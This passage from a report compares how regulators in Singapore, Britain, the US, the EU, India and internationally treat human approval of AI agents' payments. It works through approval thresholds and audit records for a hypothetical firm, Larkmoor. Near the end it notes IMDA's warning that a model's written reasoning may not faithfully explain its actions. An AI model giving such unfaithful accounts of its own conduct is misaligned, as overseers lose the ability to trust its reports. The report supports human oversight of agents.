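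Pilots and sandbox tests will follow, according to MLex's *Singapore sets AI agent safeguards for banks, financial-services firms* (2026). Larkmoor's Singapore bank could reasonably ask for records in SAFR's format, but it could not claim that MAS requires them.

### The Mills Review

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of how AI could change retail financial services by 2030, contains the fullest British discussion. The FCA's board commissioned it from Sheldon Mills, a senior official at the regulator. The board and executive decide whether to adopt his recommendations.

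Mills describes five roles people may have as AI does more of the work. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator plans and acts alongside it, and a consultant makes the decision after AI recommends one. An approver authorises actions AI has prepared, and an observer monitors AI that acts within agreed limits. Larkmoor's staff are approvers for a $40,000 invoice and observers for a $500 one.

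The last two roles may strain the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives at regulated financial firms personally accountable. Mills thinks the regime works well when AI assists or recommends. When AI acts, it may be harder to identify who was responsible for an outcome or to show that they had meaningful control. He expects better assurance tools to help and recommends clearer guidance on the reasonable steps an executive should take. An executive with a written limit and the calculation behind it would probably be in a stronger position than one whose policy required only "appropriate oversight".

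Mills also warns that uncertainty about liability could bring back human approval for everything. A bank that cannot tell who will pay for an outside agent's mistake may rationally demand its own human confirmation at each step. For Larkmoor, that would mean 10,000 confirmations a month, or about $60,000 at its usual review cost, and the $12,500 limit would have no effect.

Mills recommends that the FCA set minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers, including verifiable, revocable mandates with a set scope and limits. The recommendation gives no figures for the limits. In the FCA's own work, Mills would let AI prepare a supervisory action but require a person to authorise it.

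### What British authorities have done since

According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA will not change the Senior Managers Regime or the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Freshfields expects practical guidance later in 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need when AI could cause harm.

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published its first examples of good and poor practice. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the regulator wants risk-based controls, human oversight and clear accountability before deployment. It also plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. Larkmoor would not have to report under those rules, but it should keep the same kind of record. If its agent proposed forty payments of $12,000 to one payee and the payee cap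 held 38 of them, the near miss would be worth $456,000, even if Larkmoor recovered the first two, which went through.

In November, the FCA published expectations for companies that plan to develop or deploy agentic products. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the regulator's main concern is agents that move money, borrow or invest at speed and scale. Firms must identify which of these activities need authorisation. This requirement matters more to the company that supplies Larkmoor's agent than to Larkmoor, which only pays its own bills.

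On 14 July 2026, the Treasury published the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* by Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds, the government's AI champions for the sector. The plan proposes a framework of trust for agentic payments that would cover legal liability, standards for identifying agents, and authentication between machines, according to Linklaters' *Mansion House 2026*. Out-Law, Pinsent Masons' news service, reports that the plan gives this work "high" priority.

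The plan doesn't bind firms. The government accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to its announcement, *AI adoption plan* (2026). The government changed within days, but techUK expected the work to continue, as it wrote in *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. Business Quarter's *Treasury extends financial services AI initiative* (2026) reports that the Treasury reappointed both champions in November to coordinate the work into 2027.

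British supervisors still have little experience of unattended payments. Legal 500 reports that in a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The FCA also runs AI Live Testing, in which firms try out systems under real conditions with its support. GoCardless' *AI Adoption Plan* (2026) says the company is taking part to develop agentic commerce. If such tests produce error rates that other firms can see, they may be more useful for setting an approval limit than further principles would be.

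### The United States

US banking supervisors have left AI agents out of their main guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the guidance that banks had used for years, and a footnote in the new version excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. Malka Sprung describes the change in a working paper submitted with GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*. Sprung founded GOLDAi and has a patent pending on the kind of control the paper recommends, so the paper's proposals need more scepticism than its account of the guidance.

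The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and not following it does not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. It excludes agents, but banks that use them must still obey the law and avoid unsafe practices. According to the footnote, they should also choose suitable controls through their wider risk management.

The guidance also excludes fixed, rule-based processes. Suppose a bank uses an agent to propose payments, a statistical model to score them for fraud, and a fixed program to hold any above $12,500. Only the fraud model would normally fall within the guidance. The bank would have to manage the agent and the program under other policies, such as its operational risk and software change policies. It should make one person responsible for the whole process, or each team may assume another has tested the $12,500 limit.

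The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents. In the meantime, banks can consult the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury released on 19 February 2026. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop the framework, which isn't binding. It contains 230 control objectives, with examples of the evidence a bank might keep. Larkmoor could use the examples without adopting all the objectives.

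### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that provide or use AI in the EU. Larkmoor's payment agent would probably not count as high-risk, because it pays a company's invoices, and the Act's high-risk financial uses are assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. If so, the Act's requirement to design high-risk systems for human oversight would not apply.

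That could change if Larkmoor gave the agent other work. An agent that pays each employee a fixed salary carries out a decision someone else has made. If it also judged employees' performance and set their bonuses, it would probably fall into the Act's high-risk category for employment. Assessing whether a self-employed engineer could repay an advance might count as a creditworthiness check. Legislators postponed the start of the duties for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the paper submitted by GOLDAi.

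Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individuals from decisions that software makes alone if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, for instance where a contract requires such a decision, but the person can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the result.

The likely problem with a payment agent is that it refuses to pay. If Larkmoor's agent rejects a self-employed engineer's €3,000 invoice because it looks like a duplicate, she may be unable to pay her rent. A value limit would not help her, because it only restricts what the agent may send. Larkmoor should have a person check rejected invoices from individuals, whatever the amount.

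The person reviewing the agent's decision must genuinely consider the case. In 2023, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. If a clerk confirms every refusal by the agent, Article 22 of the GDPR would probably still apply.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers the technology that financial firms depend on, has applied since January 2025. It binds Larkmoor's German bank, but not Larkmoor. The bank must manage technology risks, test its systems, control its suppliers and report major incidents. One criterion for a major incident is costs and losses above €100,000, but this threshold doesn't determine which payments need approval.

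### India and Hong Kong

India's UPI Circle, a payment scheme designed for people rather than AI agents, lets an account holder authorise someone else, such as a relative, to pay from the account. The account holder approves each payment under partial delegation, while full delegation lets the other person pay alone, up to ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 a month under the rules introduced in 2024.

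This scheme combines a value limit with a cumulative limit, and it could work for an agent that buys groceries. Mills notes that India's UPI payment system is already integrating with AI assistants. But ₹5,000 is less than $60, so the scheme would be of little use for Larkmoor's invoices.

In a 2024 circular on consumer protection, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority asked banks to keep a person in control of decisions during the early stages of customer-facing use of generative AI. The circular was not about agents that make payments.

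### International bodies

Davidovic and Tourpe make the clearest case for a threshold. Because agents pay quickly and final payments may be irreversible, they propose that a person approve high-risk or high-value payments, identified by transaction thresholds. They would not rely on human approval alone. The note gives their own views, not IMF policy, and does not specify a threshold.

The note describes a risk that a firm's own limits cannot address. Agents built on similar models may all pay at the same moment, which could strain the payment system. If 1,000 firms each had an hourly cap of $120,000 and their agents reached it within a few minutes, $120 million would move without any firm exceeding its cap. Only a payment system operator or a supervisor could see the pattern.

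The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from major economies, consulted in 2026 on twelve sound practices for AI in financial institutions. The FSB cannot impose these practices on firms. One concerns human oversight, but in its response to the consultation, GOLDAi says the FSB's own report recognises that people cannot monitor agents' decisions in real time at scale. GOLDAi argues that people should design the rules and handle the cases that the rules refer to them.

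According to Mills, Alipay's agentic payment service processed 120 million transactions in one week of February 2026. If staff spent six minutes reviewing each one, they would need 12 million hours, or about 300,000 people working a 40-hour week. But the service had 100 million users, who made slightly more than one payment each on average and could easily have approved their own. Human approval becomes impractical when a small team has to review everyone's payments, and a threshold reduces that team's work.

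Firms can further reduce the number of human approvals by having staff approve rules instead of individual payments. In one of the FSB's case studies, an agent proposes rules for detecting fraud, and a bank's fraud team approves each rule before use. A single approval can cover thousands of payments. But a bad rule can affect as many payments, so a firm should spend more time reviewing a rule than it would a single payment.

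### Principles or a fixed amount

| Authority or document | Legal force | Human approval | Amount for agents' payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA framework | Voluntary | Checkpoints for four kinds of action | "A predefined amount", chosen by the firm |
| MAS draft guidelines | None as a draft | General expectations that cover agents | None found |
| SAFR | None | Sends some actions to a person | None found |
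| Mills | Advisory | Mandates with limits and revocation | None found |
| FCA rules | Binding on regulated firms | Oversight and accountable senior managers | None found |
| US model-risk guidance | Not binding | Excludes agents | None found |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Oversight of high-risk uses | None |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | Human intervention in some decisions about people | None |
| Davidovic and Tourpe | None | Approval above transaction thresholds | No figure |
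| FSB consultation | None | One sound practice on oversight | None found |

A fixed monetary threshold would be easy for firms to program. Customers would know how much an agent could spend without asking, and supervisors could check compliance from payment and approval records without understanding language models.

No single legal limit would suit every firm, because the right amount differs so much between them. If the law required sign-off above $2,000, Larkmoor would be about $2,500 a month worse off than with its own limit. A legal limit of $12,500 would suit Larkmoor, but another firm with the same payments might have an agent that was wrong 2% of the time. For that firm's 800 monthly payments between $2,000 and $12,500, each sign-off would cost $6 and prevent $28.80 of losses on average. If the firm took the legal limit as proof that those payments were safe and didn't review them,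 it would be $18,240 a month worse off.

Publishing a threshold also lets fraudsters keep their payments below it, and legislators may leave it unchanged for decades. American banks have reported cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s, when that sum was worth several times more than it is today.

Principles-based supervision lets each firm set a limit that fits its agent, but it also lets a careless firm write a vague policy and raise the limit whenever its reviewers are busy. Customers can't easily compare two firms that both promise "meaningful oversight". Supervisors need more expertise to judge each firm's limit, and two examiners may disagree about the same $12,500 limit.

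Supervisors could instead prescribe the method. A firm without test results might have to use a low default, such as $2,000, and could raise it only by showing how often its agent was wrong. The European fraud-rate table and GAO's old rule for payment vouchers both combined a fixed maximum with evidence from the organisation concerned. This approach would suit companies like Larkmoor, which make enough payments to measure errors. Consumers are better served by a fixed default that they can lower, because they will not run 1,500 test payments to measure an agent's errors.

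### The file for an examiner

Whichever approach supervisors choose, Larkmoor should be able to explain its approval limits to an outsider. Its bank or auditor may ask about them before a supervisor does, perhaps after a loss. Larkmoor should keep records that staff made when they set the limits, because a justification written after an incident will carry much less weight.

| Part of the file | What it should contain |
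|---|---|
| Basis for each limit | The error rate, recovery, detection and review cost behind the $12,500, $5,000 and $1,250 limits, and the directors' reasons for the $25,000 ceiling |
| Test results | The model version, the definition of an error, how staff chose the payments, and every failed or inconclusive test |
| Sign-off records | What the reviewer saw, the decision, the time it took and the reason for any refusal |
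| Reviewer tests | The planted errors, how many each type of review caught, and what Larkmoor changed as a result |
| Overrides | Who raised a cap or reopened a locked invoice, why, and when the exception expired |
| Incidents and near misses | The amount at risk, the control that worked or failed, and any change to a limit |
| Named owners | The person responsible for each limit, the program, the sanctions checks and the monthly sample |

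Each owner should be a person rather than a committee. At Larkmoor, the finance director is responsible for the limits, and the compliance officer is responsible for sanctions decisions. Someone outside the payments team should own the monthly sample, because its results may embarrass the people who run the agent.

An examiner may pick one payment and ask why it went out. For the $40,000 invoice that needed two reviewers, Larkmoor should be able to produce the invoice, the order, both signatures, the exact details that were signed and the results of both runs of the policy check. For a $900 payment that nobody reviewed, Larkmoor needs the agent's mandate, the rules that allowed the payment and the name of the person who approved those rules.

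GOLDAi recommends that an independent reviewer be able to reconstruct such a decision from the record, including the version of the policy in force at the time. Otherwise, if Larkmoor later raises its limit to $25,000, an unattended $20,000 payment from the previous year might look permitted even though it broke the rules.

An agent's own explanation and a bare record of human approval can both be weaker evidence than they appear. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so Larkmoor should keep the explanation but prove the debt from the order and delivery record. Sprung argues that a human decision is an effective control only if the reviewer has proven identity, delegated authority, the relevant evidence and a process to follow, and a name and time stamp establish only part of this.

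An examiner should also question a perfect record. If the agent's true error rate were 0.1%, a reviewer who thoroughly checked 300 randomly chosen unattended payments a month would have about a 3% chance of finding no errors in a year. Larkmoor's agent might have a lower error rate, but the examiner should ask to see how the reviewer checked the payments.

Larkmoor's US entity must keep records of transactions subject to OFAC's sanctions rules for ten years, so the file needs to remain usable when staff, software and model provider change. Twice a year, someone who has never worked on the agent should choose ten payments, including some small ones, and try to explain each from the file alone. If they cannot tell who set a limit or which rules applied, the finance director should have the gap fixed while the people who know the answer still work there.
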